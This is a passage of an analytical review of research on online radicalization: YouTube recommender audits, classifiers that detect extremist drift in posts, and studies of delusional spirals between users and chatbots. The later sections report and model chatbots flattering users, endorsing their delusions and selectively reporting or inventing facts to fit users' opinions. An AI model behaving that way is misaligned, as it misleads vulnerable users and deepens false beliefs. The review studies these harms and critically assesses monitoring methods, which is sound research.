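They took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a newer panel, 93 of them with mostly far-right news diets. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. After that, one bot kept following the real person's history for another 60 videos. The others ignored the person and followed a rule: take the top sidebar recommendation, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The difference between the real history and a rule-following bot is the measure of the user's preference:

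preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

Under all three rules, real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and it stayed about the same over the 60 videos. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

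The bot results are good evidence that the recommender, as it worked in the early 2020s, did not by itself push most people to extremes. They don't show what the same people would have watched without a recommender, because every bot used a version of YouTube that had one. The "preference" comes from people who had seen recommendations for years and clicked on some of them during the recorded period. The bots also chose videos by rule, while a person may pick the one extreme video out of 20.

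*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) may explain why some audits find that simulated users drift toward extreme videos, even if the recommender has little effect on ordinary viewers. In the paper's simulation, blindly following recommendations leads to niche content, but most users don't want that content and choose something else, so the recommender can learn to offer it less.

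Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, point out that Google collects browsing data through trackers on news sites and that YouTube's recommendations can depend on it. The recommender could therefore account for some of the match between what people watch on YouTube and what they read elsewhere, which the panel study took as a sign of stable personal taste.

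### Experiments since 2025

Most of this research measures what people watch, not what they believe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions in four experiments, in which nearly 9,000 participants used a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), people were randomly assigned balanced recommendations or ones that mostly agreed with the last video they had watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely moved their views on gun control or the minimum wage. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The 2023 version also notes that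 the design can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on especially susceptible people, which are the two conditions that matter most for a delusional spiral.

Other experiments have found effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that reward engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme content. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift remained after people returned to a chronological feed, according to the news release *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. If such shifts persist more widely, experiments that switch an algorithm off and find no change provide little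 evidence about its effects while it was on. Such persistence would also strengthen the objection that YouTube had its effect before 2019.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, come closest to tracking belief over a long period. They surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, measuring willingness to support illegal or violent action with a scale adapted from Moskalenko and McCauley. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become more extreme with those of 286 who had changed little. The first group watched videos with 7 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance. Yet their exposure to angry language fell by about 31 percent over the year, while it rose by 11 percent in the group that had changed little. As on Reddit, a monitor that flagged rising exposure to angry language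 would have pointed to the wrong group.

Chandio and Nithyanand also found that influence ran mostly from what channels produced to what audiences watched, though for anger it ran both ways in the extreme group. Their labels are noisy because each person answered questions on two political issues and the researchers kept whichever score had risen more. The larger of two random changes is positive on average, so some of the 52 may not have changed at all.

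For typical viewers since 2019, the evidence favours prior demand over recommendations as the explanation. This evidence is much weaker for the rare viewers whom recommendations affect strongly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their panel study applies to the population as a whole and provides little evidence about individuals or small groups.

### What carries over to conversation logs

A conversation log can show that a user's claims grew more extreme, but not why. The assistant may have pushed the user, or the user may have been developing mania and would have escalated without it. Determining whether assistants cause delusions requires separate evidence. A monitor can flag the escalation without identifying its cause, but the response depends on the cause, since changing the assistant's replies will help most if they are part of the problem.

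Unlike the browsing panels, chat logs contain everything the assistant offered the user. But the bot experiment is hard to repeat with an assistant. A YouTube video is the same whatever the user watched before it, so a bot can replay a viewing history exactly. If researchers replay Brooks's messages to a more sceptical assistant, his second message may not make sense as an answer to its first reply. They can instead compare single replies at fixed points in the conversation, or simulate the user, though the simulation may be wrong.

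Even detection alone requires a comparison group. *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities* (2020), an earlier study by the three researchers who traced the Reddit paths, has a good one. It matched users who later joined conspiracy forums with users who never did but who had joined Reddit at a similar time, written about as much and taken part in similar subreddits. For Brooks, the comparison group would be people who spent as many hours discussing amateur mathematics with ChatGPT in the same weeks and came to no harm. Outside researchers mostly lack access to those conversations, which AI companies hold.

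A sample chosen for its bad outcome has no such group, and it makes the path look more predictable than it was. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), for example, sorts the radicalization of QAnon believers into six types using posts by their relatives in a support forum. Those posts are good evidence of what families go through, but nobody posts there about a cousin who lost interest after a fortnight. The YouTube comments show how much the direction of counting matters. Looking back from 2018, 44 percent of alt-right commenters had been in the 2017 cohort that commented only on milder channels. Looking forward, 12 percent of that cohort's active members reached the alt-right. (The 44 percent is shaky, because the 2018 shares for the study's four cohorts add up to about 126 percent even though the cohorts aren't supposed to overlap.)

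Donated chat logs have the same problem in a stronger form. To use invented numbers, suppose researchers collect 20 logs of delusional spirals and find that in 18 of them the assistant called the user's idea a breakthrough during the first week. Early praise then has a recall of 90 percent, so it looks like an excellent warning sign. Now suppose that 100,000 people discuss their ideas with the same assistant for weeks and 100 of them end up in a spiral. If early praise occurs in 90 of those 100 conversations and in 10 percent of the other 99,900, only 90 of the 10,080 conversations with early praise lead to a spiral, a precision below 1 percent. The 90 percent recall is probably too high as well, because families have more reason to donate a log in which the assistant seems to be at fault. Collecting 200 donated logs instead of 20 would not fix the problem, since none of them would show how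 often the assistant praises people who don't spiral.

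## Classifiers that look for early signs of radicalization in posts

The YouTube and Reddit studies tracked where users went. Other researchers have tried to tell from what a person writes whether that person is becoming radical, ideally before the change is obvious. They generally build such a detector in five steps:

1. Choose accounts that will count as radicalized, and others for comparison.
2. Mark the date on which each radicalized account changed.
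3. Convert the posts from before that date into features, which are numbers such as the share of words that express anger.
4. Train a statistical model to tell the two groups apart.
5. Test the model on people whose posts played no part in the training.

The first two steps cause most of the problems. Researchers can rarely find out what an account's owner believes, so they rely on something they can observe.

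### Pro-ISIS signals on Twitter

Rowe and Saif (2016), in *Mining Pro-ISIS Radicalisation Signals from Social Media Users*, studied 154,000 Europe-based Twitter users and recorded the date on which any of them became "activated", meaning that they began to use pro-ISIS terms or share content from pro-ISIS accounts. According to Lancaster University (2016), where Rowe worked, the data consisted of 104 million tweets in English and Arabic. The university also reports that users met the language criterion once they had used words from a list of pro-ISIS terms more than five times, and that the pro-ISIS accounts included some that Twitter had suspended for supporting ISIS.

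Only 727 users, or about 1 in 210, showed any of these signs. Most of them became activated in the summer of 2014, when ISIS was publishing videos of beheadings. Before activation, they had often written about politics, using words such as "Syria", "Israel" and "Egypt" in negative contexts, and had gone through a period of contacting new people and picking up new terms. Afterwards they used more religious words. They were more likely to adopt pro-ISIS language from users with whom they shared many connections.

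Some of the change in language follows from the definition, because a user who has just written a listed term for the sixth time has already started writing differently. The burst of new contacts is better evidence, since the definition doesn't require it. Also, a user who spent that summer arguing about the beheadings could have passed the threshold without supporting ISIS. Rowe described only an association between the executions and the adoption of pro-ISIS language, and the researchers wanted more checks on their method because 727 is a small sample.

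### Fixation, identification and leakage

Another source of features is threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person is likely to attack. In 2012 the psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues listed eight warning behaviours that can precede targeted violence. Later researchers judged that text analysis could realistically detect three of them:

- Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually in more negative and angrier terms.
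- Identification means seeing oneself as a warrior, taking an earlier attacker as a model, or feeling a moral duty to a group.
- Leakage is telling others of an intent to do harm.

*Detecting Potential Warning Behaviors of Ideological Radicalization in an Alt-Right Subreddit* (Grover and Mark, 2019) looked for warning behaviours in 103,722 comments posted to r/altright during the six months up to January 2017, shortly before Reddit banned the forum. The study scored the forum as a whole each day, not individual members, and used comments from eight other political forums for comparison.

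To measure fixation, they listed the forum's most frequent and most distinctive words, found that race dominated, and built a dictionary of racial terms. They then used LIWC, a word-counting program, to calculate the daily share of words in this and other categories. A separate classifier scored hate speech and offensive language. In the table, R² is the share of day-to-day variation explained by a linear trend over time.

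| Measure in r/altright | Trend over six months | Against the eight other forums |
|---|---|---|
| Racial terms | Slight rise (R² 0.09) | No trend comparison |
| Anger in comments with racial terms | Slight rise (R² 0.11) | No trend comparison |
| Hostile words (anger, swearing, sex) | Clear rise (R² 0.39) | Steeper than in seven |
| Offensive language | Clear rise (R² 0.26) | Steeper than in all eight |
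| Hate speech | Very slight rise (R² 0.04) | Higher level than all eight, similar trend |
| "We" and "they" | Little change | Higher level than all eight |

The comparison forums make it unlikely that hostility rose only because of an angry election season. But r/altright grew from 1,000 to more than 13,000 subscribers over the same period, and the newcomers may have been more hostile than the original members, which would make the forum more hostile even if no individual member changed. When Phadke and colleagues followed individual members of conspiracy forums, they found that anger declined.

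Level alone would also have pointed to the wrong place, because r/anarchism used more hostile words on average than r/altright did.

The method could not detect leakage, meaning statements of intent to do harm. Grover and Mark wrote more than 50 phrases that can express intent, such as "we are going to" and "I want to", and read the comments that contained them, but found no pattern that would identify harmful intent with reasonable accuracy. Such phrases also begin many harmless sentences, and a "not" can reverse their meaning. Earlier researchers had probably kept false positives tolerable by searching only forums already known to contain violent extremists.

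To check the word counts, they scored 800 comments by hand, sorted them by score into ten groups, and compared each group's average score with its word count. The correlation was 0.90 for hostile words, but averaging dozens of comments hides how often the count is wrong about a single comment. For "they" as a sign of group identification, the correlation was only 0.48.

### Questionnaires scored by a language model

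Word counts ignore context. Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying the Extremes*, used a language model to compare meanings instead. The model converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers took 89 statements from psychological questionnaires on extremism and related traits, then scored how close each Reddit or forum post came to each statement:

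similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the embedding of the post and b is the embedding of the statement. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Factor analysis, which groups scores that tend to rise and fall together, reduced the 89 scores to 11 traits, including xenophobia, dogmatism and being "cold and calculating".

They then tried to predict who would join Reddit's incel forums, using 82 users who later became regulars and 100 ordinary users. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen future regular above a randomly chosen ordinary user, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.6 as early as ten months before the future regulars joined and reached about 0.9 three to four months before.

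That is a strong result for so few features, and the researchers tested the model on users held out of training. But the comparison favored the model. The 82 had been active in the incel forums in at least 10 of 12 consecutive months, so the test excluded people who visited only briefly. The ordinary users' posts came from 2014 to 2016, while the incel forum data ran from mid-2016 to 2020. The model may therefore have learned differences in period or topic as well as in the traits.

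The method can also give a high score to a post that resembles a questionnaire statement but doesn't agree with it. One woman wrote that if she ever got a job dealing with people, she would treat "below-average people" even better, because they get so little love. The method scored her as highly cold and calculating, probably because her sentence resembled the questionnaire's wording. It detected national self-interest in 60 percent of general Reddit posts but only 38 percent of posts from a white supremacist forum. One of the top-scoring general posts came from a user who preferred American jobs to Oreos made abroad. The researchers tried techniques that detect whether a text agrees with a statement, but chose similarity as a compromise between performance and the computing power required.

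### Sharing and membership as stand-ins for belief

A user's beliefs may change well before or after they join a forum, even though the joining date is a convenient marker. In the incel study by Lahnala and colleagues, average trait scores rose before users joined and then mostly levelled off. Ko, Burghardt and Muric (2021), in *Enter at your own risk*, found preliminary evidence that people use more hate words after joining a hateful forum. One user whom Lahnala and colleagues traced in detail fits that pattern better than their averages do. His word for women went from "girl" to "females" to "femoids", and his posts turned violent six to ten months after he joined. Training a detector only on posts from before the joining date would have excluded his violent posts.

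Labels based on word choice are even less reliable. *Measuring the Impact of ISIS Social Media Strategy* describes an earlier study of 3 million Arabic tweets that treated the full name "Islamic State" as a sign of support and abbreviations such as "ISIS" or "Daesh" as a sign of opposition. This rule has some basis, since Rowe and Saif also found that "ISIS" mostly appeared in negative contexts. But it would mislabel a newspaper as a supporter if its house style required the full name.

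Journalists, researchers and opponents of an extremist group also use its vocabulary. *Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter* lists news reports, harmless religious talk and arguments against extremism among the content that keyword methods misclassify. The study compared about 17,000 tweets from pro-ISIS users with 97,000 from general users, all containing the same kinds of terms, and found that the surrounding context differed. This supports including context in classifiers, but a difference between two large groups doesn't guarantee a correct judgment about one person. *Studying Jihadists on Social Media* found that the field's Twitter samples were prone to bias and that researchers had not filtered or validated them enough.

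Human labels can be unreliable too. In *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated how strongly posts called for action on a five-level scale. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.43 for French posts and only 0.13 for English posts. A model trained on a specialist contractor's French labels was scored with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and averages the results. It scored about 66 out of 100 against the same contractor's labels but about 53 against the majority view of three annotators, so much of its apparent skill was in predicting one labeller's choices.

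### Comparing people with their own past

Comparing users with the average can make someone who has always written bluntly, or always discussed Islam, look suspicious. *Detecting Psychological Change through Mobilizing Interactions and Changes in Extremist Linguistic Style* (Smith, Wakeford and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each person's posts with their own earlier ones. The study used 110 Twitter accounts that openly supported ISIS and 109 that had used the hashtag #Ramadan, so that ordinary Muslim vocabulary would not count as extremist.

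To be accepted, an account needed at least two signs of support, such as an ISIS flag as its picture or praise for suicide bombers. A second coder agreed with the first on all 110 accounts, but checked only accounts that the first had already accepted, so the agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems next to the kappa of 0.13.

The researchers trained a classifier on 4,000 tweets, then used it to score how closely each of the other 251,061 resembled extremist writing. The scores rose over time among the ISIS supporters and fell in the comparison group. The rise was modest: among supporters, an increase of one standard deviation in account age raised the odds of an extremist classification by about 15 percent. Supporters' tweets also scored higher when they combined anger, harm, threat and calls for collective action. Such tweets did not explain the rise over time, and the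 researchers couldn't say which came first.

Slang dates quickly, so the same study also tested a classifier that used only function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people find hard to control. Accuracy fell from 89 to 79 percent, which is still respectable, but the classifier no longer picked up people's change over time. That change had shown up in the slang, which will soon be out of date.

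A personal baseline reduces one kind of false positive. It won't distinguish a convert to extremism from a student who has just started a thesis on it, and new accounts have few earlier posts to compare against. Twitter was suspending ISIS supporters at the time, and many came back with new accounts under different names.

### Old vocabulary, other languages, other beliefs

Detectors can be out of date when they are published. *Understanding the Radical Mind* (2019) built a profile of pro-ISIS writing from *Dabiq*, the group's English-language magazine, which had published its last issue in July 2016. Labels based on forum membership also go out of date. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and its successor, r/Braincels, grew through 2018, so a detector that recognized only the first forum would have missed anyone who joined only the second. Smith and colleagues expect the accuracy of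 their signs to change. They also kept the signs and the word list secret to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for anyone else to check or update them.

The models that Riabi and colleagues trained also varied by language, scoring about 65 in English, 66 in French and 59 in Arabic. A shared model with a separate final stage for each language raised the French score to about 69 but did not change the Arabic score. Adding features such as the post's ideology or the names it mentioned raised the English score by at most two points and often lowered the French score. Treating the five levels as a continuous scale lowered the main score by about 8 to 12 points, but nearly all the remaining errors were only one level off. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for following a trajectory, because confusing "high" with "very high" matters less than confusing "very high" with "none".

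The team also had a language model write posts for invented people of different backgrounds. In English, the rates at which the classifier cleared posts, rightly or wrongly, differed by as much as 68 percentage points between ethnic groups. The invented posts sometimes relied on stereotypes, so the gap is a warning about possible bias but not an estimate for real users.

In the 11-trait model, white supremacists scored high on nationalism and social dominance, ISIS texts on dogmatism and state control, and incels on moral detachment. Lahnala and colleagues describe their model as cross-ideological, but they tested its predictions about individuals only on incels. Brooks's belief that he had broken modern encryption would probably have scored low on most of the 11 traits.

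### Tests with half the cases positive

Smith and colleagues reported 89 percent accuracy on a set of 4,000 tweets, half of them extremist. They selected the extremist tweets for clear support of ISIS or violent extremism and excluded tweets with any of the same signs from the other half, so the set had few borderline cases. Of the tweets the classifier flagged, 90 percent were extremist. If a detector made errors at the same rates on accounts, and only 1 in 210 accounts was extremist, as in Rowe and Saif's study, only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

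The same problem does not show up in the incel study's AUC of 0.9, because AUC compares one future regular with one ordinary user at a time, however rare future regulars are. A better test would keep the real proportions of the two groups and include many journalists, researchers and angry opponents.

Human reviewers can remove some false positives, and Riabi and colleagues recommend that models only provide context for human decisions. They did not measure how many errors such a review would catch. Reviewing only the flagged cases also doesn't find the ones the classifier missed. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched for extremist documents in language model training data, but the documents rejected in the first stage were difficult to recheck, so it reports only a lower bound on how common extremist documents were. To estimate recall, reviewers would also need to read a random sample of unflagged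 cases.

### Features that survive in an assistant conversation

An assistant's log contains the person's words but almost none of the social data that platform researchers use.

| Feature | Use in platform research | Available in an assistant conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Language change | New terms; drift from a person's earlier writing | Yes |
| Fixation | Growing share of text on one subject, in angrier terms | Yes |
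| Stated intent | Phrases such as "I am going to" | Yes, with the surrounding exchange |
| Network | Shared connections; sudden new contacts | No |
| Sharing | Reposts from known extremist accounts | No, unless the user pastes or mentions them |
| Audience | Followers and public replies | No |

Without data on a person's social network, a classifier loses a useful signal, since Rowe and Saif found that the network strongly influenced who adopted pro-ISIS terms. Private conversations also have no forum to join, so researchers can't label people by forum membership, which is the easiest method.

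The remaining features need adjusting. In r/altright, "we" marked loyalty to a group, whereas in a chat it often means the user and the assistant, as in "can we fix this code?" The assistant, as well as the user, may introduce new vocabulary. A comparison with Brooks's earlier messages about recipes and work emails would have picked up "chronoarithmics" on its second day, though no word list would have contained it. Fixation is easy to measure but easily misread, since someone writing a novel or preparing for an exam also returns to one subject for weeks.

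Stated intent may be the signal that becomes most useful when classifiers are applied to assistant conversations instead of posts. Grover and Mark had isolated comments from strangers, while a conversation log shows what "I am going to" refers to and what the user said the day before. Beşgül (2026), in *Early Detection of Lone-Wolf Radicalization*, proposes that chatbots track emotional cues and "narrative drift" in this way, using the Chail case as an example of missed warnings. Beşgül did not test the proposal on any conversations.

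## How delusional belief builds up between user and assistant

Classifiers built to detect radicalization score what one person writes, but in a conversation with an assistant, much of the text comes from the assistant. A monitor that reads only the user's messages would miss half of the process if the assistant is changing the user's beliefs, but very little if it is merely repeating them.

### A feedback loop or an older illness

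*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that user and assistant amplify each other. A user mentions a suspicion, and the assistant, whose training rewarded agreeable answers, validates it. The validation seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider, so the user writes the next message with more confidence. The assistant generates its next reply from the conversation history, which now includes that message, so the reply goes further too. Users also bring their own biases, such as a preference for information that supports what they already think. People with psychosis may be at greater risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

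The title refers to a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classical cases a psychotic person passed a delusion to a close companion, and that software can't be psychotic. This is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't affect the hypothesis, because a loop requires only that each side's messages change the other's. Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs.

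The researchers' own test simulated both sides of the conversation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a worried employee whose team had gone to lunch without them, another played the chatbot, and a third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid user messages next (coefficient 0.37), and the effect of user messages on chatbot messages was slightly larger (0.45). Two language models can therefore produce the loop, although some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

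The rival view is that the assistant only supplies the content of a delusion that would have grown anyway. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, come close to this view. They point out that patients have long believed they were receiving personal messages from radio, television and websites, and they regard chatbots as the latest such source. They concede that chatbots, unlike books and films, answer the user. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, put much more weight on this difference. They suggest that an assistant may help construct the delusion because it mirrors the user's language and produces endless personal content without checking it against reality.

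Hospital records suggest that both kinds of case exist. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The researchers found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, and another 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose notes did not mention chatbot use. The second group fits the rival view. In the first group, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

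Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened were in their first psychotic episode, compared with eight in the other group. Early psychosis may make people more susceptible to a chatbot or lead them to use one more. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had been similarly unsure whether the cases in the media were new illnesses or old ones getting worse. The Vanderbilt study can't settle this because it used clinicians' notes, not chat logs. It also included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so it would have missed someone like Brooks.

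### How users describe the onset

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks and gradually moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. One described "a resource tool" that eventually turned into "some emotional venting".

In a recurring pattern, participants developed a large theory with the chatbot, on subjects including cryptography, quantum physics and metaphysics. The chatbot praised them so much that it sometimes became an intellectual authority for them. Several came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, and some formed romantic or other attachments they had not sought. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster about the same interviews, one participant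 accuses the chatbot of "planting seeds of grandiosity". Another believed that the Tao was speaking to them directly and that they had a job to do. Some rejected their families' concerns. One tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral.

Much of this matches Brooks's account, including the patents that some participants pursued and the strangers they wrote to. But Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community of people who had already concluded that they had been in a spiral, and asked them to recall how it began. Someone who brought a private suspicion to the chatbot could sincerely remember the chatbot suggesting it, whereas chat logs record who wrote it first.

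### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them. A language model labeled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

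The researchers then asked how well earlier labels predict the next one. They allowed for four paths of influence: from assistant to user, from user to assistant, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the assistant's earlier messages to its later ones. Two of these paths end at each speaker, so the equation for a message has two terms besides a baseline:

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

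The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the message endorses a delusion. Increasing the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline α is the log-odds when no earlier delusional message has any influence. z₁ is the influence that has built up from the other speaker, and z₂ is the influence from the speaker's own past messages. Each β converts the corresponding influence into log-odds.

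Each z changes with every new message t from the speaker on the receiving end:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t − 1) + u(t))

Here u(t) is the new impulse. On a path between speakers, it is the number of delusional messages the other speaker has sent since the receiver's last message, usually 0 or 1. On a path from a speaker to themselves, it is 1 if their previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. The model adds the new impulse to what remains of the older ones, then multiplies the total by e^(−λ), so impulses fade faster when λ is larger. Each z starts at zero in a new conversation.

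Mehta and colleagues estimated a β and a λ for each path:

| Path | β | λ | Half-life, in the receiver's messages | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to assistant | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Assistant to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The β values are averages across participants. Participants varied most in how strongly they influenced the assistant, though 19 people are too few to measure this variation well.

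### Following a single message

Suppose a user writes one delusional message and nobody endorses a delusion again. The user's influence on the assistant starts at 5.68. The equation shrinks it once before it acts, so the assistant's next message receives 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25. A single delusional message from the assistant starts at 1.25 and reaches the user's next message as 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or about 0.53. The two influences then fade at different rates:

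| Receiver's messages since the impulse | User's influence on the assistant | Assistant's influence on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The two curves cross where 5.68 × e^(−1.51n) equals 1.25 × e^(−0.86n), which gives n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns if the speakers alternate.

The assistant's baseline of −2.57 corresponds to a probability of about 7 percent that a message endorses a delusion when nothing has built up. One delusional message from the user raises this to about 21 percent for the assistant's next reply. One delusional message from the assistant raises the user's probability of sending one from about 5 to 8 percent.

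Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on assistants, while assistants have a longer-lasting influence on users. That is correct, but by the time the assistant's influence overtakes the user's, both are only about 0.17 log-odds. Summed over all later messages, one delusional message from the user still has a larger effect on the assistant (1.61) than one from the assistant has on the user (0.92). The assistant's average influence is higher in these logs (0.38 against 0.24), mainly because it endorsed delusions nearly twice as often, but that difference is within the margin of error.

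The assistant's influence on itself stands out much more clearly. It averages 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the assistant's next message endorses a delusion. For about a quarter of the assistants' messages, it was above 2 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. The users' influence on themselves was that high for only 3 percent of their messages. The assistant's influence on itself also stayed elevated longest, with a detectable correlation across 17 of its messages, compared with four for the user's influence on the assistant.

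The frequency of delusional messages also explains much of this. Self-influence has a similar half-life for users and assistants, and one delusional message adds about 4.0 log-odds in total to the assistant's later messages and 3.0 to the user's. But the assistant sends more delusional messages, so each arrives before the effect of the last has faded.

If the assistant has endorsed the delusion in every recent message and the user stopped doing so some time ago, the estimated equation gives an 81 percent chance that the assistant's next message endorses it again. If the user has endorsed the delusion every time and the assistant never has, the chance is only 28 percent. Conversations this one-sided are probably rare in the logs, so these figures are extrapolations. They still suggest that a user who begins to doubt the delusion may get little help from an assistant that has long been agreeing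 with it.

### Why time order does not prove cause

To test whether the assistant only echoes the user without influencing them, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the path from assistant to user. This reduced model fitted the data worse, with a log-likelihood of −130,192.91 against −128,698.67 for the full model. Twice the difference is about 2,988, far above the 16.3 needed for significance at the 0.001 level with three fewer parameters.

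With so many messages, though, a small influence can produce a very large test statistic. Averaged over the users' roughly 181,000 messages, the improvement raises the probability the model assigns to what a user actually did next by about 0.8 percent, for example from 0.700 to 0.706.

The test establishes what economists call Granger causality, meaning one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. Mehta and colleagues describe this time order as necessary but not sufficient for a cause, since something else may be driving both series.

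An assistant's reply can help predict a user's next message without influencing it. This could happen when a user is becoming manic and the assistant only echoes them. The yes-or-no label records that the user's message endorsed a delusion, but not how extreme it was. The assistant responds to the whole message, so whether it goes along with the delusion may carry some of the missing information. Errors in the labels add to this problem, because the model treats every label as correct. The labeling model also read the three preceding messages for context, so the assistant's reply could affect how it judged the user's next message.

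The self-influence result has similar weaknesses. An assistant may keep endorsing a delusion because of its earlier replies, or because the topic hasn't changed or the user has given it standing instructions. The mechanism for self-influence is at least known, since an assistant generates each reply from text that includes its previous ones, while nobody can inspect what led a user to write their next message.

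All 19 people had relatively severe episodes, and the data, like other donated logs, include no harmless conversations for comparison. An experiment that assigned some people to a more delusional assistant and others to a less delusional one would provide far better evidence of cause, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical.

### How agreement can mislead an ideal reasoner

A mathematical model can't show that assistants cause delusions either, but it can show whether agreement alone would be enough. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is unsure between two possibilities, for example that vaccines are safe (which is true in the simulation) or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

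1. The user states an opinion, choosing each possibility as often as she believes it. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 percent of rounds.
2. The bot draws two new facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth and a 40 percent chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it accurately, while a sycophantic bot says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it must invent it.
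4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the bot is impartial.

Each reply that supports the falsehood multiplies the odds the user gives it by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50 percent confidence in the falsehood reaches 99 percent once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

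The study ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy, defined as the share of rounds in which the bot is sycophantic. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common even when the bot was sycophantic in only 10 percent of rounds, and at 100 percent they occurred in half of all conversations. A bot that is always sycophantic responds without regard to the truth, so the result depends on which opinion the user happens to voice early on. A bot that invented facts at random also caused some spirals, but fewer, because its inventions didn't follow the user's opinion.

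Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that can report only true facts but chooses which one to mention. Delusional spirals were rarer than when the bot could make things up, but they still increased with sycophancy. We can work out why from the simulation's settings. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports this claim 40 percent of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the claim, which is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent of the time. If the bot is sycophantic in every round, its true statements push her further from the truth on average once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood.

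Warning the user helps but doesn't fully prevent spirals. In another version, she knew that the bot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, and she could detect a bot that invented facts if it was sycophantic most of the time. A truthful sycophantic bot was harder to detect and misled the informed user more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks continued even after he began to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy.

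### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends heavily on the user starting with real doubt. If she initially gives the false opinion a 50 percent chance of being true, she voices it in about half of the early rounds, and the bot supports it. A user who gave it one chance in a thousand would voice it in about one round in a thousand, and a sycophantic bot would support the truth in the others. The model therefore better explains how an open question becomes a conviction than how someone arrives at an outlandish idea. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer overall, though sycophancy still makes them more common.

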